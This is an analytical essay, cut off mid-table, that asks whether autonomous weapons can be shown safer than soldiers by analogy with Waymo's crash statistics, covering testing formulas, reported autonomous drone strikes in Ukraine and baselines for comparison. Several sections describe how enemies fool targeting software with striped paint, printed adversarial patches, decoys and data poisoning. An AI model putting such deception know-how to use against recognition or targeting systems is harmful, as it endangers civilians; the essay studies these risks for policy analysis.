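### Does caution cost lives?

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) reports 39,254 deaths on US roads in 2024 and estimates 36,640 for 2025. Jonathan Slotkin, the neurosurgeon who compared driverless cars to a successful drug trial, thinks many of these deaths result from a double standard.

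Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a substation fire that cut power to much of San Francisco on a Saturday night in December 2025. Some Waymos stopped at dark traffic lights and waited for remote staff, who couldn't keep up with the requests for help. The stranded cars made the news. Slotkin says that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day and that those deaths didn't make the news. (NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works out to about 100 a day.) Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the blackout, and none of them crashed.

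Slotkin's explanation is that nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealized version of themselves and demand far more of it than of real drivers. He thinks this slows the adoption of a technology that already prevents serious injuries, and that people die as a result. He acknowledges that the main figures come from Waymo, but points out that peer-reviewed studies have reached similar conclusions.

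The fair comparison is with real drivers, and the potential gain is large. If driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving and halved the deaths on those miles, about 1,800 fewer people would die each year. But nobody has shown that they would halve deaths on rural highways or icy roads. Waymo's driverless miles so far total less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

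The harm from caution also depends on the rule. A law that put a human driver back in every Waymo in Phoenix would probably cause injuries. California's ban covers only freeways, where the cars have repeatedly failed and where there is not yet a comparable record showing that they are safer than people. There is therefore no good estimate of how much harm the ban does, or whether it does any. Human driving is also changing. Traffic deaths fell in 15 consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, and driverless cars cover too few miles to be the main reason. Anyone estimating the lives lost to delay has to compare the cars with human drivers in the year the cars would arrive, who may be safer than today's drivers.

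### What the road evidence gives the argument

The argument's second premise, that the machine harms fewer people than a person doing the same job, is true of Waymo's cars on the streets where it has tested them. Over 271.3 million miles, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. By the formula for the harm a mandate causes, requiring average human drivers would have meant about 840 more injury crashes. This assumes that people would have driven the same miles anyway. If Waymo led them to travel more, they would have to go more than five times as far as they would otherwise have gone by car before injury crashes increased.

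The evidence for the third premise is weaker, because the premise requires showing that the machine is safer *before* it takes over. Waymo's cars had to drive millions of miles without a driver before anyone could make this comparison. The company uses other evidence, including simulations, to decide whether to release new software. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the cars with a simulated Waymo. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the car that had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other car. Waymo's record since then suggests that its confidence was justified, at least on surface streets. But Cruise also put driverless cars on the road in San Francisco, and its early record was worse than that of human drivers.

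One company's success could not show that another's cars were safe in the same city, or even that its own were safe on the freeway, so it cannot show that a weapon would be safe. Anyone applying the argument to war needs harm rates for a particular weapon in particular conditions, and for the soldiers it would replace.

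## How much testing would show that a weapon is safer than a soldier?

The rarer a type of accident is, the longer a machine has to run before anyone can tell whether it causes fewer than people do. Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles still provide little evidence about whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Attacks in war probably go wrong much more often than car trips do, so it would take far fewer trials to show that a weapon is safer than a soldier, provided someone could find out what happened in each one.

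### Miles on the road

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. It starts with the easiest case, in which the cars kill nobody during the test.

Call the chance of a death in any one mile F. The chance of getting through a mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is Rⁿ. Suppose a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of such a clean run. A car that manages it is then probably no deadlier than that, and statisticians say they have 95% confidence in the result. For any level of confidence C:

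C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, so R is 0.9999999891. With C at 0.95, the top of the fraction is about −3.00 and the bottom about −0.0000000109, so n is 275 million miles. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3 divided by F. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

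A clean run of that length shows only that the cars are no worse than people. If they are better, but do sometimes kill, a different formula gives the distance needed to show it:

n = m × (1.645 / (h − m))²

Here h is the human death rate, m is the machine's true death rate, and 1.645 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. If the cars are 20% safer than people, m is 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles and n is about 5 billion miles. A test of that length has only 50% power, so cars that really were 20% safer would fail it half the time. Raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars.

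Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles. That mileage would give 94.8% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than the average American driver was in 2013 if nobody had died in a crash with one, but at least one person has. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot, ended up in front of a second car and died in the hospital. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes deaths that someone else caused. With one death, the confidence drops to 79%, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles to reach 95%. The comparison is rough because the 2013 figure covers rural highways and freeways, while Waymo's mileage comes from city streets.

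In the first half of 2026, Waymo's total grew by about 17 million miles a month. At that pace, it would take another 23 years to reach 5 billion miles. A bigger advantage would show up much sooner. If Waymo's cars are 80% less deadly than human drivers, which would be in line with its injury results, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they beat the 2013 rate. Waymo could reach that total by early 2028. The 87% figure comes from counting deaths exactly instead of using the second formula, which relies on an approximation that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes as inaccurate when there are few crashes.

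### Engagements in war

The natural unit for a weapon is the engagement. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often soldiers wrongly hit civilians, so any calculation has to assume one. If they do so in 1 engagement out of 100, R is 0.99 and ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is just over 298. An autonomous weapon would therefore need 299 engagements in a row without a wrongful hit to show, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is no higher than the soldiers'. A single mistake would raise the total to 473 engagements. Showing a 20% improvement, from 10 errors per 1,000 engagements to 8, would take about 5,400 engagements by the second formula, 0.008 × (1.645 / 0.002)².

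| Assumed human error rate | Clean run that matches it | Trials to show a 20% improvement (50% power) | Trials to show a 20% improvement (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 engagements | 59 | 1,100 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 engagements | 299 | 5,400 | 12,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 engagements | 2,995 | 54,000 | 124,000 |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 5 billion miles | 11 billion miles |

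Weapons need fewer trials than cars because the assumed error rates are much higher. In every row, a test with 50% power must run until the machine has made about 43 mistakes. That takes 5 billion miles for a car, but only 5,400 engagements for a weapon if soldiers err once in 100.

The table could encourage people who want to use these weapons, since a large army in a long war might carry out several thousand engagements. If a weapon made 80% fewer mistakes than soldiers, 628 engagements would have an 87% chance of showing that it was better. Kalra and Paddock also mention a less demanding test, which checks only that a machine is no more than slightly worse than people. If "slightly" means 20% and the weapon is actually 20% better, this test would need about 1,350 engagements, again at 50% power.

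But 43 mistakes in a combat trial would be 43 wrongful attacks on civilians. Soldiers would have made about 54 over the same 5,400 engagements, so the trial would have prevented about 11. Nobody could know that beforehand, and if the weapon proved worse than the soldiers, the trial would have caused additional deaths. Testing self-driving cars on public roads has the same problem, but a company can begin with a safety driver at the wheel.

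### Autonomous attacks so far

Most recent public reports of autonomous weapons attacking people come from Ukraine's war with Russia, and none of them gives an error rate. One account, which became public on June 10, 2026, describes a battlefield test that reportedly took place around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* relays a New Scientist interview in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that ten small drones flew to the front in a "Terminator mode", with no video link or connection to a pilot. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

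Kokhanovskyy supplies drones and has an interest in their reputation. Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine officially forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Even if every detail is true, ten engagements without a mistake would give less than 10% confidence that the drones could match soldiers who err once in 100, and would rule out only error rates above about 26%. The test also couldn't show whether the drones can tell soldiers from civilians. If only soldiers were in the area, a drone that attacked everything it detected would have had a perfect record.

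In the other incident, on July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) both summarize a *New York Times* investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The drone was a Molniya, a type that looks like a model airplane.

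The case that it was autonomous is fairly strong. The drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent out radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in this drone wasn't encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images it used to stay on course and code that showed which kinds of targets it had been trained to recognize. They think an operator sends the drone toward a place such as a gas station, where it picks out something like a propane tank by itself. All of this comes from one side in the war. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians doesn't appear in the article.

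Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defense minister says Ukraine has also been testing systems in Crimea that choose targets independently. Nobody has reported any deaths from them. Russia also has a drone called the V2U. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the think tank CSIS, Ukrainian specialists found no parts in captured V2Us that would let an operator control them, and observers have seen V2Us select targets on their own in battle.

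A harm rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of engagements, and the number of engagements isn't public for any of these weapons. Russia may have launched a few dozen autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia before July 6, or several hundred. The reports are also a poor sample. Investigators and journalists will look into a strike that kills three civilians at a gas station, but they may not look into one that correctly hits a truck in a field or mistakenly hits a farmer there.

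### Finding out whom the weapon hit

When a driverless car injures someone, the car records the crash, the company has to report it to the government, and the victim is usually still there. After an attack in a war zone, the attacking army may not be able to reach the place, and it may be hard to tell whether the dead were soldiers or civilians. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons may make this worse, because a drone that works without a data link can leave no operator logs or video.

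Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, goes further and says that when jamming cuts a drone off, it becomes impossible to verify what it saw or targeted. That is too strong as a general claim, since the investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned from a drone's computer what its makers had trained it to attack. But that doesn't show what the drone detected in its last seconds. A drone could store its own video, but a successful attack destroys the drone. The drones that investigators recovered more or less whole had failed to explode, so the best physical evidence is likely to come from failed attacks.

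If a weapon's errors are harder to discover than a soldier's, testing it in more engagements won't correct the bias and can make people more confident of a wrong answer. Suppose soldiers flying piloted drones wrongly hit civilians 10 times in 1,000 engagements, and their video reveals every case. An autonomous drone wrongly hits them 16 times in 1,000, but it sends back no video and investigators discover only half the cases. The official record will show 8 errors for the machine and 10 for the soldiers, so the machine will look 20% safer even though it wrongly hits civilians 60% more often.

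Even with good evidence, people may disagree about what counts as a mistake by the machine. In Zaporizhzhia, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. One analyst might record a navigation failure that doesn't count against the targeting software, while another might count the three civilian deaths against the weapon as a whole. And if the gas station had no military use, the people who chose it broke the law before the drone selected anything, so a soldier who steered the drone perfectly would have done no better. Waymo's researchers can avoid most such disputes by counting every crash that hurts someone. Counting every civilian death would be similarly simple, but it would mix mistakes with deaths that a commander foresaw and the law allowed.

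### A thousand engagements that count as 93

The formulas treat each engagement as independent of the others, like a fresh roll of the dice. Fifty drones that attack the same village on the same afternoon aren't independent. They run the same software in the same light, and if one of them mistakes a tractor for a tank, the others probably will too. Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always come out the same. When engagements come in groups of size g, the total is worth only this many independent ones:

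total / (1 + (g − 1) × ρ)

If 1,000 engagements come in 20 groups of 50, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so they carry about as much information as 93 independent engagements. If none of them went wrong, a calculation that ignored the correlation would put the weapon's error rate below 0.3 per 100. The corrected calculation only puts it below about 3 per 100, which is three times the rate assumed for soldiers. With groups like these, the clean run of 299 engagements would have to be about 3,200, and the 5,400 would have to be about 58,000.

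The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and there is no public data on autonomous weapons from which to estimate the real one. It could be lower for weapons that armies use one at a time in many different places. It could be higher for weapons like the Zaporizhzhia drones, which flew in groups, came in waves and presumably ran much the same software. Driverless cars can also make the same mistake as one another, as when three Waymos entered the same closed freeway, but Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas and from ordinary trips at all hours.

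### Weapons that change during the test

Kalra and Paddock warned that their figures were optimistic, partly because developers fix faults as they find them, so the car changes during a long test. This problem is probably more serious for a weapon in wartime. An army that used an autonomous weapon in 100 engagements a month would need four and a half years to reach 5,400, and it would be unlikely to leave the software unchanged for that long while the enemy was learning to fool it.

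A strict tester would restart the count after every update. That seems wasteful if the update changes little, and some researchers have looked for a way to keep the earlier evidence. One of them, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, thinks Kalra and Paddock's approach is unrealistic because it ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a car before it drives at all. The researcher and several colleagues therefore asked how much safe driving adds to that confidence, and later extended the method to cover changes in the car or its use. They found that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that confidence after a safe record depends heavily on confidence before it.

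How much a clean test record should reassure someone depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a weapon is either good, with 1 error per 1,000 engagements, or bad, with 20 per 1,000, and it completes 100 engagements without an error. Someone who was 50% sure that it was good should now be 87% sure. Someone who began at 90% should be 98% sure, and someone who began at 10% should still be only 43% sure. A manufacturer and a skeptical government could therefore both reason correctly from the same record and disagree about whether to use the weapon. To agree, they would need evidence about its design that both trust.

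### The missing record for soldiers

All these calculations assume the soldiers' error rate is known. Waymo could build its human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. There is no comparable public record of soldiers' engagements that gives the time and place of each and identifies those that wrongly hit civilians.

Kalra and Paddock thought the human rate was uncertain even for drivers. Many crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be behind them by the end. They concluded that a proper test should account for this uncertainty, which requires more data. For weapons, estimating the soldiers' rate as well would raise the 5,400 engagements to about 12,200 by machines and another 12,200 by soldiers, at 50% power.

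Those engagements would also have to be alike. If armies use autonomous drones mainly where jamming makes piloted ones useless, the two will fly different missions against different targets, and a lower error rate might only mean that the autonomous drones had easier missions. Medical researchers deal with this problem by randomly choosing which patients get the new treatment. A commander could similarly choose at random which attacks need a person's approval, but only where a person could give it.

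### Simulators, test ranges and near misses

Since test-driving alone would take too long, Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other evidence, including simulations, staged scenarios and small pilot programs. They warned that even all of this evidence together might not show that the cars were safe before the public began to use them. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence came in.

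Testing weapons on a range has a great advantage over testing them in battle because the testers know what every target is. They can set out dummies and old vehicles, have actors walk in front of a drone that carries no explosive, and count every mistake without hurting anyone. Three hundred trials would be easy to arrange. Testers can also include many hard cases that might come up only occasionally in months of fighting, such as a farmer carrying a tool that looks like a rifle.

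The score depends on the mix of cases in the test, though. A weapon might make 1 mistake per 1,000 engagements in open country and 50 per 1,000 in villages. If a tenth of the trials took place in a mock village, it would make about 6 mistakes per 1,000 overall, fewer than soldiers who make 10. In a war where half of the fighting was in villages, it would make about 25. Testers can correct for this if they know where the army will fight and have tested enough in each setting, but not if the war includes a setting they didn't think to test.

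Simulated trials cost even less, and a developer can run millions of them overnight. But if the simulator renders smoke badly, every run with smoke in it will repeat the same error, which is an extreme form of the clustering problem. Waymo can check its simulator against hundreds of millions of miles of real driving, while a weapons developer has far less real data because few autonomous attacks leave a full record. An enemy's behavior is also harder to simulate than a commuter's.

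Ranges and simulators are therefore much better at showing that a weapon is bad than at showing that it is good. A drone that can't get past a building, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, should fail an inexpensive test long before it flies over a city. Passing that test is only weak evidence that a drone will perform well over a new city. Ranges could also supply some of the missing data on human performance. If soldiers and software judged the same few thousand scenes under the same time limits, testers could compare how well each recognizes targets. The soldiers wouldn't be frightened or short of sleep, so the results would probably overstate how well they do in combat.

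Another way to save time is to count something more common than the harm we want to prevent. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement with 80% power takes 11 billion miles for deaths but 161 million for reported injuries. This works if whatever reduces injuries also reduces deaths, which is plausible for crashes.

For a weapon, the closest equivalent is a near miss, when the software selects a civilian and something stops the attack. An army could collect near misses by running the software alongside soldiers who still make every decision. The software would record what it would have attacked, and reviewers would study each case in which it and the soldier disagreed. Similarly, each time a safety driver took over a self-driving car, the company's engineers worked out whether the car would otherwise have crashed.

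This seems the most promising of the substitutes, because the software and the soldiers would face the same scenes in a real war and nobody would die because of the software's mistakes. Reviewers would still have to determine which was right when the software and the soldiers disagreed, and check a sample of the cases where they agreed, since both could be wrong. The method also depends on a working video link, so it couldn't cover the jammed areas where an army has the strongest reason to let a drone choose its own targets.

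## What changes when an enemy is trying to fool the machine?

A test record is useful only if future conditions resemble those of the test. On the road they mostly do, so Waymo's results from this year are a good guide to next year's in the same cities. In war, the enemy can watch how a weapon behaves and has a strong incentive to change the conditions until it fails. A weapon could pass a fair test in spring and make far more mistakes than soldiers by summer, even if its software hadn't changed.

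### Why a road record carries over

Nearly everyone on a road wants to avoid a crash. Drivers brake for a car that behaves oddly and pedestrians step back from it, so other people make up for some of the machine's mistakes. Engineers design signs and signals so that drivers new to the area can read them at speed. Roads also change slowly, and nobody redesigns a new kind of scooter because Waymo's software has learned to recognize it.

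A self-driving car's future miles come from about the same distribution as its past miles. Software can fail when the distribution shifts, even without an enemy. ARI, an American AI policy group, gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition program, whose training images at first came only from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and analysts wanted to track refugees, Maven was of little use until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. More images were enough to fix the problem because nobody had altered the landscape to confuse Maven.

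### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once built a detector to spot people approaching a squad of soldiers. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the machine without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* takes the story from a book by Paul Scharre, who cautioned that the result didn't show what AI could do by 2023, and detectors have improved since then.

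The experiment is still a good guide to testing a weapon. If the Marines had walked around for a seventh day, the detector might have scored extremely well. It failed because DARPA gave them a reason to beat it, which an enemy would also have.

An enemy can raise a weapon's overall error rate without making the software worse at anything, by creating more of the situations it already handles badly. Suppose a weapon wrongly hits civilians in 5 of every 1,000 ordinary engagements, but in 250 of every 1,000 around a type of van that both fighters and civilians use. If such vans appear in 1% of engagements, the overall rate is about 7 per 1,000 (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 250), which is lower than the rate for soldiers who make 10 such mistakes per 1,000. If the enemy notices and moves its troops into these vans until the vans appear in 30% of engagements, the weapon's rate rises to about 79 per 1,000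 (0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 250).

Testers who know about the vans can allow for them. But as Defense One (2015) pointed out, they can only protect a system against risks they know about, and an enemy is looking for the ones they don't. A fairer test would pay a team of soldiers to defeat the weapon and record how long they took. Even then, the result would only cover the tricks the team thought of.

### Paint, decoys and printed patterns

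In early June 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* cites experts who think the paint is aimed at the software in Ukrainian drones, because it wouldn't hide a truck from a person. The stripes make the trucks look different from the pictures the software learned from. Ukrainian developers can retrain it on pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians can then change the pattern. Experts quoted in Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* expected any vivid pattern to work only briefly.

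Nobody has published hit rates for striped and plain trucks, so it isn't clear whether the paint works. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a comment from a British defense institute, notes that the effect depends on the drone's sensors and software, and on whether it also has a thermal camera. Ukrainian officials say their system distinguishes real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

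A subtler method is to have a computer design a pattern that disrupts a particular detector. Tests from the air have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed patterns on car roofs and sharply reduced an older detector's confidence that a car was present. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found no detectable effect in a physical trial of printed decals, though the trial couldn't rule out a modest one. These results suggest that success in simulation is a poor guide to success in the field.

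Woo and Lee assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. This can be realistic even for a secret weapon, because weapons fall into enemy hands. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators could read the recognition software in the Zaporizhzhia drone. An enemy who recovers a working copy of the software can test disguises on it in private.

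Most of these tricks are meant to make a weapon miss a real target or waste itself on a false one. They don't directly hurt civilians, but the response to them can. Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and the weapon treats anything above some threshold as a target. If striped trucks score too low, the quickest fix is to lower the threshold, but then more farm trucks will pass it too. Retraining is better but takes time and new pictures, and the enemy controls what many of those pictures show. ARI also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with training data so that the software learns, for example, to classify civilian vehicles as military ones.

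### Jamming and the last kilometer

Ukraine's drones have become more autonomous mainly because of jamming, the use of radio noise to break the link between a drone and its pilot. Michael Horowitz told Schneider that Russian jamming kept cutting off Ukrainian pilots, so some drones can now finish an attack alone if the link fails in the last kilometer. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the software can lock on to a target from about 1 kilometer away in combat, up from 300 meters, and from 2 kilometers in ideal conditions.

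In many of these attacks a person has already picked the target, and the software only has to keep following it. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last kilometer in 36 seconds, which leaves little time for the scene to change or for the enemy to substitute something else. Such a drone could build up a good record, but that record would provide almost no evidence of how the drone would do if it had to search for its own targets for an hour.

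Jamming is the best argument against requiring human control of drones that choose their own targets, because a rule that a person must approve each attack would ground the drone wherever the enemy can cut the link. It is also a good argument for requiring human control, because in those places the enemy is actively interfering and nobody would be watching who could notice that something looked wrong. ARI argues that the cases for and against autonomy rest on the same facts here.

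An enemy can also send false signals. Russia mixes unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine, with a lens that makes them look much like armed Shahed drones on radar. Maurin (2026), who runs a company that develops decoys, writes in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that, according to media reports, these decoys have made up half of the swarms. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more. This difference helps explain why Ukraine developed interceptor drones that cost about $2,500.

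### One flaw in every weapon

Suppose 1,000 soldiers each decide independently once a day whether to shoot, and each has a 1% chance of being wrong. They will make about 10 mistakes a day and almost never more than 25. Now suppose 1,000 drones share a flaw that a rare condition triggers on one day in 100, causing them all to make the same mistake. They will also average 10 mistakes a day, but they will make none for months and then 1,000 in a single day.

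The formula for lives lost to a mandate treats the two cases as equal. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argues that the drones are more dangerous, even if each one is less likely to fail than a human-controlled weapon. A thousand mistakes in a day could wipe out a village or start a war that nobody intended. Scharre says human mistakes tend to be "idiosyncratic", because different people in the same situation may reach different conclusions.

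Soldiers in a unit share orders, training and rumors, so a false report can also mislead all of them, much as several sources misled Ray Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan. Still, the mistake is unlikely to spread to every platoon in an army at the same time.

When an enemy is trying to fool the machine, even the averages no longer match. The one bad day in 100 happened by chance, but an enemy who discovers the flaw can trigger it every day until someone fixes it. The army may not notice right away, especially if its drones send back no video.

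The harm also depends on how much each weapon can do after it goes wrong. Scharre compares Harpy, which can circle for more than two and a half hours, with HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar and flies for about four and a half minutes. If both mistook a civilian radar for a military one, HARM could hit only what lay in its narrow field of view, and the crew could stop launching them. Harpies already in the air might be impossible to recall, though each could destroy only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking until it had fired them all. An army that can't rule out shared flaws can therefore limit the damage by restricting how long its weapons search, how large an area they cover and how many it launches at once.

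Self-driving cars also share flaws. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because they might drive into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). But no enemy was steering the cars toward closed roads while the company worked on a fix.

### Driverless cars have enemies too

A man in Denver has egged Waymo's cars about 30 times since September 2026 (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). He stops a car by pulling his Toyota in front of it, then surrounds it with traffic cones, which the car's software treats as marking a closed area. Waymo put the total cost of the incidents at roughly $2,000 (Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). Elsewhere, people have slashed the cars' tires and set them on fire. *Waymo Under Fire For July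 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes an attack that left a passenger helpless inside the car.

Researchers have found more dangerous tricks. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape made image-recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and others in which tape on the road led a car to swerve toward oncoming traffic. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet and cut its power while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and the journalist could do little about it. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

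Self-driving cars have enemies too, so someone who rejects autonomous weapons merely because an enemy could hack or trick them should worry about cars as well. The two cases differ mostly in how many people are trying to interfere and what they want. The Denver man wants to stop the cars, and few people want to make them crash. Waymo's record already includes the hostility its cars normally meet, but it would be a poor guide to their safety if a foreign army began attacking the fleet.

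A self-driving car that can't interpret its surroundings can also usually stop, which makes it safer. A weapon that held its fire whenever it was uncertain would protect civilians in the same way. But an enemy could then disable it as easily as the man with the cones disables a taxi, and its owners would be tempted to make it less cautious.

### Soldiers fall for tricks as well

On the night of January 5, 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk and didn't know who held a trench. He made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner. The call had fooled people who were listening in, and their reaction revealed who held the trench. Maurin says he has no such observation for automated classifiers, so his idea that deception can overload them is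 a proposal.

Russia is also placing dummy rocket launchers near well-hidden real ones to mislead Ukrainian drone operators, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*. CSIS says AI software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided developers keep giving it new battlefield data. If CSIS is right, requiring human control could make an army easier to fool, at least by those methods.

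Nobody has published the relevant comparison, which is between the error rates of soldiers and machines when an enemy is trying to deceive both. They probably fail in different ways. A soldier might miss a camouflaged truck that a thermal camera would pick up, but would surely be suspicious of a cardboard box with giggling coming from inside. Using both might therefore reduce mistakes, as long as the soldier has enough time and information to disagree with the machine.

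In some settings an enemy has little room for deception. Horowitz says about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, many of them for defense against missiles. A missile has to fly fast toward a ship to hit it, and paint can't disguise its speed or course. An attacker might trick a ship's Phalanx gun into wasting ammunition on decoys, but there are usually few civilians in the line of fire. Defensive systems still make mistakes, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, partly because their crews had only seconds to react. Most of these systems also follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, unlike software that learns from pictures. Their long service is a much stronger argument for autonomous defense at sea than for autonomous attacks in a town.

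### Does everyone want civilians told apart?

Dombrovszki anticipates the objection about deception in a footnote. He accepts that camouflage and mimicry are normal in war and rare in traffic, but he thinks this doesn't affect distinguishing combatants from civilians, because "everyone is interested in the clear-cut differentiation" between the two.

Dombrovszki is often right about regular armies. Governments put soldiers in uniform and mark hospitals partly to protect their own people. Civilians and law-abiding attackers both want civilians to be recognized. But fighters who are weaker than their enemy may survive only by looking like civilians, and he himself lists guerrillas without uniforms among the hard cases. The signals become unreliable if even one side gains from confusion. The 1977 Protocol prohibits killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, which suggests that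 some fighters are tempted to do so.

When fighters disguise themselves by traveling in ordinary vans, they endanger civilians, because a van becomes weaker evidence for both soldiers and software that the people inside are harmless. Some attackers also do not care whether they hit fighters or civilians. Dombrovszki expected autonomous weapons to operate only in militarized zones, where a malfunction would be unlikely to endanger civilians, but the Zaporizhzhia drone exploded near a gas station in a city.

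People who are surrendering fit his argument better, since they want the other side to notice. They may drop their rifles, raise their hands or wave a shirt, and software would have to recognize all of these from above, perhaps through smoke. If developers solved that and programmed a drone to spare anyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers could learn to raise their hands whenever they heard a drone and pick up their rifles once it had gone, much like the traffic cone trick. A human soldier can be fooled too, but can keep watching, shout an order or take the person prisoner, none of which a small exploding drone can do.

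The law also protects wounded soldiers who can no longer fight, but they may be unconscious and unable to signal. They are hard for software to identify as protected even when no one is trying to deceive it, because they still wear the uniform it was trained to detect, and lying still could mean injury, death or an ambush.

Dombrovszki points to several existing aids, including transponders, which broadcast an identifying signal, and limits on where and when a weapon may attack. Fighters could steal or copy a civilian transponder. Limits on place and time are harder to defeat because they don't depend on how anyone looks, but false satellite signals could lead a drone outside its permitted area if it navigates by satellite.

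## Which civilian deaths would be averted, and compared with what?

Anyone who says a machine saves lives is comparing it with a baseline, which is whatever people would have done without the machine. The baseline for a driverless taxi is fairly obvious. If Waymo didn't exist, people would drive most of the same trips on the same streets.

An army without an autonomous weapon has several options. It could send an average soldier, who may be tired and under fire, or a well-trained crew with hours to study the target. It could give a soldier software that points out civilians near the target but leaves the decision to the soldier. It could use a remotely piloted drone or a cruder weapon, such as unguided artillery. It could also not attack.

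### The same drone against six baselines

Suppose an army wants to destroy rocket launchers on the edge of a town, and its autonomous drones kill 6 civilians in every 100 attacks. With these invented figures, the drones save lives compared with two of the alternatives and cost lives compared with the other four:

| What the army would otherwise use | Civilian deaths per 100 attacks | Effect of switching to autonomous drones |
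|---|---|---|
| Unguided artillery | 40 | 34 fewer deaths |
| Average soldiers under fire | 9 | 3 fewer deaths |
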